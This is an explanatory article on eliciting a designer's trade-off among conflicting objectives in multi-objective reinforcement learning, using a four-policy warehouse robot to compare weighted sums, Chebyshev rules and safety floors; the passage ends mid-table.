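# Learning a designer's trade-off among several objectives, and how the rule that combines them shapes what a system optimises

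## The task and the terms it needs

Preference elicitation for multi-objective systems means finding out how much each of several conflicting objectives matters to a person, so that a machine can follow that person's trade-off. The machines are mostly planners and reinforcement learners, programs that choose actions over many steps to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A dam's controller, for example, has to produce electricity, store water for irrigation and keep the lake from flooding its shores, but storing more water raises the risk of a flood. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually handle such conflicts. They combine the objectives into one reward, with a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power and a deduction whenever the farms go short of water. Then they run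 the learner, look at its behaviour, and change the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) still describes reward design as trial and error, and notes that behaviour is highly sensitive to a badly set reward.

Engineers need such numbers because the controller can follow only one course at a time, and the objectives alone don't determine which. When one course produces more power and another leads to fewer floods, choosing between them requires a ranking of the trade-offs that comes from outside the objectives.

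The trade-off should come from the designer, meaning the person whose preferences the system should follow (many papers say "user" or "decision maker"). This need not be the engineer who writes the code; for a dam it is more likely a government. Designers can often say which of two behaviours is better without knowing what numerical weight to give safety relative to speed. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a new train line that makes a transport system more efficient but blocks a beautiful view. An economist could price the view by the fall in nearby house prices, but that forces people to express what they want in an unnatural form. Choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, so decision analysts show the alternatives first and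 ask about preferences afterwards.

Even a designer with a clear sense of the right exchange rate would have trouble choosing the weights. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the weight on power won't necessarily double the power output, because the relation between the weights and what the trained system achieves may well be non-linear.

### Definitions

A Markov decision process is the standard model of choice over time. It has states, actions, a distribution over starting states, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the reward that follows. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the multi-objective version, the reward is a vector with one number per objective.

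A policy is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation. A deterministic policy always takes one particular action there, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random with set probabilities. The value vector of a policy π is the list of expected totals it earns, one per objective:

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward vectors that arrive step by step while the system follows π.

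One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of value vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies.

A scalarization is a function f that turns a value vector into a single number, so that policies can be put in a single ranking. Its weight vector w specifies how much each objective counts. The most common scalarization is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's value by its weight and adds the results. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

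Regret measures how much a wrong choice costs. If w* stands for the designer's true weights, the regret of a policy π is the best score available minus the score of π, both by the true trade-off:

regret(π) = max f(V(π′), w*) − f(V(π), w*), with the maximum over all policies π′.

In these formulas f acts on expected totals. That suits a robot that repeats the same shift every day, because good and bad days average out. Hayes and colleagues contrast this case with that of a patient who undergoes a treatment once. For the patient, one should apply f to each possible outcome and then take the average. The two orders of calculation give the same result under a weighted sum, but they can favour quite different policies under a non-linear rule.

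### Four policies for a warehouse robot

A warehouse robot has four deterministic policies, scored on throughput and on safety, with higher numbers better.

| Policy | Throughput | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 10 |

Throughput falls and safety rises with each row down the table. In any pair of policies, the upper one moves more goods and the lower one is safer, so neither dominates the other. All four policies are therefore Pareto-optimal.

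The objectives can still rule out some policies. A fifth policy at (3, 7) would be worse than C on both throughput and safety, so nobody who wants more of each has a reason to run it. Roijers and colleagues show that this kind of pruning is safe for any scalarization that increases whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. But pruning can't choose among the policies on the front. In a single-objective problem, each policy has one number, so any two policies can be compared. Vectors are only partially ordered, and that order doesn't rank any of the robot's policies A to D against each other.

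B is undominated only among deterministic policies. A robot that tossed a fair coin each morning to choose between A and C would average (7, 4.5), which matches B's throughput and is safer. Roijers and colleagues prove more generally that mixtures of a few deterministic policies can dominate policies that no single deterministic policy dominates. They add that choosing at random is sometimes inappropriate, for instance when treating patients. If the warehouse staff likewise insist on knowing how the robot will drive, B remains a candidate, although no weighted sum ranks it first.

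With two objectives, a single number w sets both weights, with w on throughput and 1 − w on safety. If an engineer guesses w = 0.5, C scores 6 and the other three score 5.5 each, so the robot runs C. Suppose the designer's true trade-off is a weighted sum with w = 0.7. Then A scores 7.3, B 6.1, C 5.2 and D 3.7, and the regret of running C is 7.3 − 5.2 = 2.1. The robot optimised the right objectives but gave them the wrong relative importance, an error called misweighting.

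Some researchers would deny that problems with several objectives need special treatment. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. If so, throughput and safety could always be combined into a single reward. Roijers and colleagues reply that this requires first writing down the scalarization and then building a single-objective process whose expected return equals the scalarized value, and that either step may be impossible, infeasible or undesirable. The dispute matters less than it seems for a designer who cannot state weights, because even if a suitable scalar reward exists, someone still has to find it.

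A more troubling objection is that the designer may not have a complete ranking. A designer shown A and D might decline to choose, despite paying attention and not considering them equal. Drago and colleagues, following a 1962 argument by Robert Aumann, treat this answer as rational and call it incomparability. Each option is better on some objective, and the designer has not settled how much of one objective to give up for another. Common practice is to discard such answers. The robot still has to run something, so an engineer or an algorithm fills the gap with a ranking that isn't the designer's.

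### Before, after or during optimisation

A designer can specify the trade-off at three different times. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) uses the traditional names: a priori methods take preferences before the search for a solution, a posteriori methods after it, and interactive methods during it.

Asking for the designer's preferences before training takes the least computation. Once the designer has fixed the weights of a weighted sum, the vector reward becomes an ordinary scalar reward, and a standard algorithm can solve the problem in a single run. However, the designer must choose the weights without having seen any of the policies they lead to. Hayes and colleagues criticise the trial and error that follows on several grounds. An engineer who stops at the first acceptable behaviour has tried only a few of the possible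 rewards, and the result can be arbitrarily far from the best one available. They cite two studies on engaging a wet clutch both fast and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results; the later one tried several utility functions and settings and found some better policies. A single reward also makes the system's decisions harder to explain. If a household robot breaks a vase, a scalar reward can be used to show only that swerving would have scored so many points lower, whereas separate objectives can be used to show that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The system also needs retraining when the designer's preferences change.

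Asking after means computing the whole front, or a set of policies that contains a best one for every weighting, and letting the designer pick. The designer doesn't have to guess at weights before seeing the results, and can switch to another policy later without computing it again. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that pays for pollution at a price that changes daily. Planners compute the set once, and each day's price selects a policy from it. Asking after would be the obvious method for the warehouse robot, because the designer could compare all four policies in a table. In larger problems, a front can contain infinitely many policies, and much of the effort goes into policies that the designer would never consider. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that lists about seventeen objectives for the purchase of a single tank, and it is hard to imagine anyone looking over a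 front in seventeen dimensions. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025), which deals with the balance between the privacy of a data set and the accuracy of what one can learn from it, calls it inefficient to explore an entire front in order to keep one point.

Interactive methods are designed to avoid both problems. In the usual loop, as Miettinen and colleagues describe it, the method computes the best and worst attainable value of each objective, shows them to the designer, and produces one Pareto-optimal starting solution. The designer indicates what she wants, the method generates one or more new solutions to match, and she picks the best so far. This repeats until she stops. In the robot example, a first round might ask her to compare A with C. If she prefers C, that is a reason to search nearer the safer end next and offer her D. The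 method computes only solutions close to what she wants, and she never has to compare many at a time.

Answering questions takes the designer's time and attention in every round, and the optimiser has to wait for her. Her answers are only as good as her understanding of the questions, and Miettinen and colleagues warn against overloading her. They list three ways the process can end: she finds something she likes, she gets tired, or the algorithm's stopping rule takes effect, in which case someone should check that she agrees.

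Miettinen and colleagues count learning as a major advantage of the interactive approach. The designer discovers what is attainable and how the objectives depend on one another, and may revise what she wants. This is surely good for the decision, but it makes it harder to infer a fixed w from her answers, since the early ones may describe a preference she no longer holds. Miettinen and colleagues accept this and care more about "psychological convergence", the designer's own conviction that she has found the solution she wants, than about convergence to the maximum of some function.

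### Where the methods came from

Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with multiple objectives* (1976, republished 1993) teaches a "confused decision maker" to examine his feelings systematically until he can make trade-offs among values. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) had circulated the manuscript at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. Steuer and Zionts, in *Short MCDM History*, credit the 1976 book with establishing multiattribute utility theory as a discipline. In that theory, an analyst questions the decision maker, writes the utility function mathematically, and uses it to compute the expected utility of each alternative. It works best on fairly short lists of alternatives, such as the possible sites for an airport.

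In *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem* (1976), Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius drew on goal programming and Zionts's earlier work to develop an interactive method. It assumes that the decision maker has a utility function but cannot write it down, and that the function is linear in the objectives or, more generally, concave. A program proposes particular trade-offs, the person answers yes or no, and each answer constrains the weights. Zionts and Wallenius proved that the procedure converges. A later extension, *Interactive multicriteria linear programming*, deals with the contradictions that arise among those constraints when the real utility function is curved. In *Multiple Criteria Decision Making, Multiattribute Utility Theory*, Wallenius, Dyer and colleagues (2008) contrast the two schools, explaining that interactive optimisation usually does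 not try to capture the utility function. It uses implicit information, such as which of two solutions a person prefers, to steer towards the solution she likes most.

Researchers began using vector rewards in Markov decision processes at about the same time. Roijers and colleagues cite a linear programming method from 1977, a planning method from 1980 that covers every linear weighting, and a proof from 1982 that policies which change over time can dominate fixed ones. Their survey sorted the field by what is known about the weights, and the 2021 guide by Hayes and colleagues added a scenario in which the system learns about its environment and the designer's preferences together. More recent work relies on comparisons. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the hand-written reward with a multi-objective reward model fitted to preference data. Drago and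 colleagues divide related research by what the person has to do: judge under a weighting that the system supplies, judge each objective separately, or judge overall with a weighting that the system doesn't know. The last is closest to the warehouse designer's position.

### The steps in order

Hayes and colleagues recommend collecting what is known about the designer's utility, and deciding which kinds of policy are allowed, before choosing an algorithm. If the designer can judge behaviour but cannot state weights, the next steps are as follows.

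1. Choose the rule that combines the objectives. For the robot this decides, among other things, whether B can ever win.
2. Question the designer, for instance by showing two policies and asking which is better. If nobody has written down a score for "safety", the answers must help to define that too.
3. Infer the weights, or a range of weights, that would explain the answers.
4. Decide whether another question is worth the designer's time. One test is minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any choice of policy can still guarantee.
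5. Check that the chosen rule can explain the answers at all. If no weights fit, more questions of the same kind will not help, and the rule itself may need changing.
6. Optimise the system on the result. The robot can simply look up one of four policies; a language model has to go through training.
7. Look for harm from a wrong weighting, starting with the situations in which a small error in w would change the system's behaviour most.

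## What a weighted sum selects, and what its weights mean

With two objectives, the weighted sum of a value vector V is

f(V, w) = w × throughput + (1 − w) × safety.

For the warehouse robot, each policy's score is then a linear function of w: 1 + 9w for A, 4 + 3w for B, 8 − 4w for C and 10 − 9w for D.

| w | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 8.2 | D |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | C and D tie |
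| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | C |
| 7/13 | 5.85 | 5.62 | 5.85 | 5.15 | A and C tie |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | A |

D scores highest for every w below 0.4, C for w between 0.4 and 7/13 (about 0.54), and A for every w above that. B never scores highest, because it outscores A only if w is below 0.5 and outscores C only if w is above 4/7 (about 0.57), and no w meets both conditions. B comes closest at w = 7/13, where it scores 0.23 below A and C.

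So no set of weights can represent the preference of a designer who prefers B. Some non-linear rules do select B, such as one that requires a safety score of at least 4 and then maximises throughput. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The owner likes the site with both because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but it has less ore. If the amount is small enough, no pair of mineral prices makes that site the best choice, and an owner who still picks it is using a non-linear rule, knowingly or not.

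The weighted sum has a computational advantage that helps to explain its popularity. Writing w for the whole weight vector, the weights pass straight through the sum of rewards:

w · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] = E[ w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + … ].

Fixing the weights therefore turns the vector reward into an ordinary scalar one. A single-objective problem of this kind has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the system doesn't need to randomise or remember earlier states. If the rule is non-linear, there may be no such optimal policy.

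Sometimes the weighted sum is the right rule. If the mine sells its ore on an open market and the owner cares only about revenue, the weights are the prices per kilo.

### The convex hull and the jumps

If we plot the four policies with throughput on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, all points with the same score for a given w lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). Maximising the weighted sum means sliding this line up and to the right as far as it can go while still touching a policy. When w is small, the line is nearly flat and the last policy it touches is D. As w grows, the line gets steeper. At w = 0.4 its slope is −2/3, which matches the segment between C and D, so it touches both. At w = 7/13 its slope is −7/6 and it touches both A and C.

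B lies below the segment between A and C. At a throughput of 7, the segment has a safety of 4.5 and B has only 4, so the line always passes B before it has passed both A and C. If B had a safety of 5, it would lie above the segment and have the highest weighted sum for every w between 0.5 and 4/7.

In the multi-objective literature, the convex hull is the set of policies that win for some w. In geometry the term covers the whole outline of a set of points, including the lower left side, which is irrelevant to someone who wants more of both objectives. Roijers and colleagues call a set of policies a convex coverage set if it contains a winner for every w. For the robot, A, C and D form such a set. If the designer's trade-off is certainly a weighted sum, an engineer can delete B before asking her anything, but if it might not be, deleting B could remove the policy she wants.

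The geometry also explains why the robot's behaviour changes in jumps. Raising w from 0.41 to 0.53 has no effect, but raising it from 0.53 to 0.55 moves the robot from C to A, which increases throughput from 4 to 10 and reduces safety from 8 to 1. An engineer who wants slightly more throughput than C provides can't get it by adjusting w. A small error in w can also change the behaviour a lot or not at all. Close to a switch point, though, the two policies score almost the same, so a designer whose true trade-off is linear loses little.

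Hayes and colleagues describe another way to read the weights, from work by White and Kim in 1980. On this reading, only one of the objectives is the true one, and the robot doesn't know which. A w of 0.7 then represents a 70% belief that throughput is the true objective, and no observation changes that belief. Finding a best policy for every w becomes the same problem as finding one for every belief. Researchers have used this to adapt algorithms for planning under partial information to problems with several objectives.

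### Pareto-optimality and positive weights

If every weight is positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. A policy that dominated it would do at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, so it would have a higher weighted sum, which is impossible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this result for any class of policies, deterministic or not.

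The result fails if a weight is zero. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two of five options score (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). With all the weight on the first objective, these two tie, and an optimiser may return (0.8, 0.2) even though (0.8, 0.7) is better on the second objective. The option returned is then only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves every objective.

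People often confuse this result with its converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. The converse is false among deterministic policies, and B is a counterexample. It becomes true if the designer allows randomised policies and the decision process has finitely many states and actions. B still maximises no weighted sum, but it is no longer Pareto-optimal, because mixtures of A and C fill in the segment between them and the mixture at (7, 4.5) dominates B.

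Grand-Clément's proof starts from how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The policy's value on one objective is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by that objective's reward for the state and action, so the value vector is a linear function of the frequencies. The frequencies that policies can produce are defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, so they form a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides and no dents. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function maps a convex polytope to another convex polytope, so the attainable value vectors also form one, which is the convex hull (in the geometric sense) of the deterministic policies' value vectors.

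Weights for a given Pareto-optimal point on this polytope come from a linear program that maximises the plain total of the objectives over all attainable vectors at least as good as the point on every objective. The point itself is the only such vector, because nothing dominates it. Linear programming duality gives each "at least as good" condition a multiplier of zero or more, and one plus the multiplier is a suitable weight for that objective. For the mixture at (7, 4.5), the multipliers are 1/6 for throughput and 0 for safety, so the weights are 7/6 and 1, or 7/13 and 6/13 when rescaled to add up to 1.

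All the weights are positive because the attainable set has flat sides. If the set were a quarter of a disc, the point with the most throughput would be Pareto-optimal, but it would maximise the weighted sum only when safety had a weight of zero.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) finds the same flat-sided shape when the objectives are long-run averages rather than discounted totals. It also shows that the deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of the underlying polytope of frequencies differ in exactly one state. To reach a point on the edge between them, a system needs to randomise only in that state. The two actions may need unequal probabilities, because the two policies can visit the state at different rates. If the first policy is in that state 20% of the time and the second 10%, an even blend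 of their results requires taking the first policy's action on two-thirds of visits.

Even with randomised policies, an engineer can't necessarily obtain a given Pareto-optimal point by setting the weights. The mixture at (7, 4.5) maximises the weighted sum only at w = 7/13, where it ties with A, C and every other mixture of the two. A standard algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will return A or C. At w = 0.53, only C maximises the sum. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two options that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights, both options and all their mixtures tie, and at any other weights one of the two pure options maximises the sum. They conclude that a weighted sum gives poor control over the result, and recommend the Chebyshev scalarization partly for this reason. An engineer who wants the mixture under a weighted sum has to compute A and C separately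 and then combine them.

The polytope result also requires every objective to depend on the same transition probabilities. Throughput and safety on one warehouse floor meet this requirement, but an engineer who has two rival models of how the floor behaves, and treats performance under each as an objective, violates it. Grand-Clément gives an example in which two actions have opposite effects in the two models. A policy that takes one action and then switches to the other earns 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. The only policy that earns 1 in the first model without changing its rule over time earns 0 in the second. The attainable vectors still form a convex set if policies may depend on history, but maximising even the equally weighted sum is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

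### When a designer would refuse a mixture

The coin toss between A and C averages (7, 4.5), half a point safer than B. Running A two days in three and D on the third averages only (7, 4), which is no better than B. Roijers and colleagues warn that only mixtures of neighbours on the hull are Pareto-optimal, and A and D are not neighbours because C lies between them.

The robot doesn't need a coin. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White's 1982 paper with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the first two, with no randomness, is worth about (15.8, 14.2). The warehouse could similarly publish a rota with A on odd days and C on even days. Over a long period this also averages (7, 4.5), and the staff would know each morning how the robot would drive.

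Grand-Clément raises the objection that randomising gives part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners. The rota would answer that objection, but it would still leave the staff with a safety score of 1 every other day. This matters if the designer cares about each run, like the patient mentioned earlier, rather than about average totals. If R is the vector of total rewards from one run and u is the designer's utility function, a designer who cares about averages maximises u(E[R]), and one who cares about each run maximises E[u(R)].

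Hayes and colleagues call these the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return, and illustrate them with a commuter. If her employer is flexible about starting times, she can be late on some days as long as she is usually on time, so a route with a good average journey time suits her. If the employer fines her for each late arrival, the outcome of each journey matters, because arriving early on some days doesn't make up for arriving late on others.

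Suppose the warehouse designer values each shift at the lower of its two scores, and every shift scores exactly what the table of policies lists. A shift under B is worth 4. A shift under A is worth 1 and one under C is worth 4, so the coin gives her 2.5 on average, and she prefers B. If she instead takes the lower of the two long-run average scores, the coin is worth 4.5, the lower of 7 and 4.5, and she prefers the coin.

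This reversal can't happen under a weighted sum, because the two calculations agree. A designer who chooses B over the mixture must therefore care about something other than a weighted total of throughput and safety. She may be judging each day separately, or she may dislike unpredictability, which neither objective measures. Asking her for more precise weights won't help in either case. Hayes and colleagues give a more extreme example, a dam policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the whole reservoir onto a town. They would rule it out even if its other outcomes were optimal.

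Judging each run separately makes planning harder. Roijers and colleagues imagine a system that also values the lower of two totals and must choose between a reward of (4, 4) and a reward of (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), because that gives (5, 5) instead of (9, 4). The current state is the same in both cases, so the system has to remember what it has earned so far.

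### Units, ranges and swing weights

If the designer's w is 0.7, one point of throughput is worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of safety. The weight has no meaning beyond this rate of exchange, and the rate depends on the size of a point. Suppose an engineer starts counting throughput in units twice as large, so that the four policies score 5, 3.5, 2 and 0.5. Nothing in the warehouse has changed, but at equal weights the totals are now 3 for A, 3.75 for B, 5 for C and 5.25 for D, so the choice moves from C to D.

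To keep the original trade-off, the engineer must double the weight on throughput relative to safety, from 1:1 to 2:1. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, C scores 4 and the others score 3.67, so C is again selected. Adding a constant to every policy's throughput needs no correction, because it raises every score by the same amount.

So a sentence such as "safety matters twice as much as throughput" doesn't give an engineer enough to go on. How much safety, and how much throughput? Scores such as "safety 8" are especially prone to this problem because, unlike kilos or crates, they have no natural unit. An engineer who builds a safety score has some influence over the trade-off already, before anyone has mentioned weights. (In training, differences in how widely the rewards vary can have a similar effect.)

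Decision analysts usually deal with units by rescaling each objective so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The weight then measures the value of going from worst to best, so the wider the available range, the greater the weight should be.

Suppose a designer's true w, on the original scales, is 0.45. Over all four policies, throughput and safety both run from 1 to 10, so her weights on the rescaled objectives are also 0.45 and 0.55. If management withdraws A and B, throughput runs only from 1 to 4, a range of 3, and safety from 8 to 10, a range of 2. Her rescaled weights should then be in the ratio 0.45 × 3 to 0.55 × 2, or about 0.55 for throughput and 0.45 for safety. On the rescaled objectives C scores (1, 0) and D scores (0, 1), so C wins, as it does on the original scales by 6.2 to 5.95. If she keeps her old rescaled weights, the robot runs D, even though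 her preferences haven't changed.

Swing weighting is a way of asking for weights that makes the ranges explicit. The analyst describes an imaginary option with the worst available level of every objective. With all four policies available, this is a robot at (1, 1). The designer chooses the objective she would most like to raise from its worst level to its best, and this change, or swing, gets 100 points. She then rates every other swing relative to it. If she gives throughput 100 and safety 43, dividing each score by the total gives weights of about 0.7 and 0.3. To get weights for the original scales, the analyst divides each weight by the width of its objective's range and rescales the results to sum to 1. Both ranges here are 9 wide, so the weights stay the same.

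Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding compared swing weighting with three alternatives by asking 200 people to weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. In the ratio method, people state how many times as important one attribute is as another. In the trade-off method, they adjust two options until they are indifferent between them. In pricing out, they express a change in each attribute as an amount of money.

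Experiments suggest that people don't adjust their weights enough when ranges change. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and elicited weights by direct ratios and by regression. People adjusted less than the theory requires with both methods, though the bias was smaller with regression. According to a later tabulation, the average adjustment in their experiments was about a third of the full amount. If the warehouse designer also made only a third of the full adjustment, her weight on throughput would rise from 0.45 to about 0.48, and the robot would still run D. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared direct importance ratings with trade-off and swing weights, and found that the direct ratings didn't change with the range at all.

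The people in these experiments can be defended. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) examined the criticism that stated importance weights ignore ranges. Its two experiments suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and don't want to revise their weights because of a rather spurious change in the set of options. For example, a warehouse manager asked about safety may be thinking of warehouses in general, so it would be odd for her to change her mind because two policies were deleted from a list.

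This seems a fair account of what people mean, but the weights then belong to a range the analyst can't see, and the formula would apply them to a different range. Von Nitzsch and Weber also tested weights based on an intuitive range and did not find them superior to weights elicited over other ranges. It is probably safer not to ask for importance in the abstract. A designer can choose between whole policies, say (10, 1) and (4, 8), without stating a weight, and an analyst can infer one for the original scales from her choices.

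### Objectives with different discount rates

The value vector defined earlier uses one discount factor for all objectives, but a designer might want two. For example, she may care much more about this year's throughput than about throughput three years from now, but almost as much about an injury in three years as about one today.

Suppose the robot can run any of the four policies each year, and throughput starts with four times the weight of safety. The yearly discount factors are 0.45 for throughput and 0.9 for safety. Throughput's weight relative to safety then halves every year, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2, 1 and 1/2, and w falls from 0.8 to about 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33. The best plan, as seen from the start, is to run A for two years, C in the third year and D from then on.

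But if the robot replans in the third year with the designer's original rule, it starts again at w = 0.8 and runs A. Each year it would plan to become safer later but never do so. To carry out the original plan, the robot has to use w = 0.5 in the third year, so it must know how long ago the plan began. Giving each policy a fixed reward could not produce this plan, because the policy with the highest reward in the first year would also have the highest in the fourth.

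A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Pitis shows that when objectives have different time preferences, combining them consistently requires a reward that depends on history. This counts against the reward hypothesis in its usual form, because the problem arises even when the rule is a weighted sum and the designer has stated her weights exactly.

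In the warehouse example, an engineer can avoid the problem by adding the number of years elapsed to the robot's state, which makes the planning problem larger. Alternatively, the engineer can impose a single discount factor, which overrides what the designer wants for at least one objective.

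## Thresholds, worst-case rules and priority orders

No weighted sum selects B, so a designer who wants it needs a non-linear rule. Several common ones select different policies for the robot because they treat a bad score on one objective differently. In the calculations below, each rule applies to a policy's expected totals and the robot must choose one of its four deterministic policies, unless mixtures or single shifts are mentioned.

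### Chebyshev scalarization

The Chebyshev scalarization starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best conceivable score on every objective. It multiplies a policy's shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight, and ranks policies by the largest result:

minimise, over policies π, the largest of wᵢ × (zᵢ − Vᵢ(π)).

The best throughput and best safety among the four policies are both 10, so the ideal point is (10, 10). At w = 0.6, the scores are as follows:

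| Policy | Weighted sum | Weighted shortfall, throughput | Weighted shortfall, safety | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 5.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 5.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| D | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |

The weighted sum picks A, and Chebyshev picks B. Only the larger shortfall affects the Chebyshev ranking. B's larger shortfall is in safety, so raising its throughput from 7 to 9 would leave its score at 2.4, while half a point more safety would improve the score to 2.2. The rule suits a designer who thinks that strength on one objective can't make up for weakness on another. It would misrepresent the preferences of a designer who would gladly give up a tenth of a point of B's safety for two more points of throughput.

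As w rises, the choice moves from D to C at 2/11 (about 0.18), to B at 0.5 and to A at 0.75, so every policy wins for some w. The reason is general. To select a particular Pareto-optimal policy, an engineer can set each weight in inverse proportion to that policy's shortfall. B falls short by 3 on throughput and 6 on safety, which gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a weighted shortfall of 2 on both. Any policy with a lower score would have to fall short by less than 3 and less than 6, so it would dominate B, and no policy does. (For A and D, which have no shortfall on one objective, the ideal point has to lie slightly beyond the best scores.)

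Weights don't carry over between the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule. At w = 0.3, the weighted sum selects D and Chebyshev selects C; at w = 0.7, the weighted sum selects A and Chebyshev selects B. In a weighted sum, w/(1 − w) is the rate at which one objective is traded for the other. Under Chebyshev, it sets the ratio between the shortfalls, so at w = 2/3 the designer accepts two points of shortfall on safety for every point of shortfall on throughput.

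Positive weights also guarantee less under the Chebyshev rule than under a weighted sum. At w = 0.7, B's larger weighted shortfall is 2.1, on throughput. A policy at (7, 3) would tie with B at 2.1, despite being less safe and no faster. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the result that a solution is weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it minimises the Chebyshev score for some weights. Engineers commonly break such ties by adding a small multiple of the total weighted shortfall to the score.

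The choice of ideal point can also change which policy is selected. If someone believes that a much safer robot is possible and moves the ideal point to (10, 14), the choice at w = 0.6 changes from B to C, even though the policies are the same. Under a weighted sum, adding a constant to every safety shortfall would not affect the choice. During training, nobody knows the best attainable scores, so the learner has to estimate them. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the best reward found so far, and concede that training may become less stable when a new best appears.

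If the designer allows mixtures, the Chebyshev rule selects one of them over B. At w = 0.6, running C on about 56% of days and A on the rest averages roughly (6.6, 4.9), which makes both weighted shortfalls about 2.03. A weighted sum can only make this mixture tie with A and C, whereas the Chebyshev rule selects it over both. Qiu and colleagues recommended the rule for this kind of control.

### Smooth Chebyshev

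Neural networks learn by following gradients, and the maximum in the Chebyshev rule gives them an awkward one. Only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall contributes. When another objective takes over as the worst, the gradient jumps. Smooth Chebyshev replaces the maximum with

μ × log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/μ ),

which the learner minimises. The number μ, which must be positive, controls the smoothness. As μ approaches zero the ranking approaches that of plain Chebyshev, and as μ grows it approaches that of the weighted sum.

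At w = 0.6 and μ = 1, B is chosen because its score of 2.84 is lower than A's 3.63. At μ = 10, A is chosen, with 8.89 to B's 9.04. The choice switches a little above μ = 5. So μ is part of the trade-off, although it looks like a technical setting. An engineer who raises it to steady the training may also switch the robot from B to A.

Lowering μ too far can leave a network with almost no signal about some objectives. At μ = 0.1, more than 99% of the pressure to improve on B comes from its safety score. The network can then lose the features it needs for the neglected objectives, an effect that Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) call gradient starvation in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*.

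### A floor on one objective

Many designers would find it easier to state a minimum than a weight. A floor c on safety gives the rule

maximise throughput, subject to safety ≥ c.

With a floor of 4, policies B, C and D qualify, and the rule selects B because it has the most throughput. Raising the floor to 5 excludes B, so the rule selects C for floors up to 8, then D up to 10. Above 10, no policy qualifies. The rule rejects any policy below the floor, however high its throughput, and gives no credit for safety above it. It would be strange for a designer to hold exactly this preference. A designer who sets the floor at 5 gives up three points of throughput because B is one point short on safety, and she might well have chosen 4 if she had seen the table first.

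The designer also has to specify whether the floor applies to the average across shifts or to every shift. Suppose again that each shift scores exactly what the table of policies lists, and that the designer lets the robot switch policies from day to day.

| Floor on safety | Every shift must meet it | Only the average must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | B every day, throughput 7 | A on 4/7 of days, C on 3/7, throughput 7.43 |
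| 5 | C every day, throughput 4 | A on 3/7 of days, C on 4/7, throughput 6.57 |

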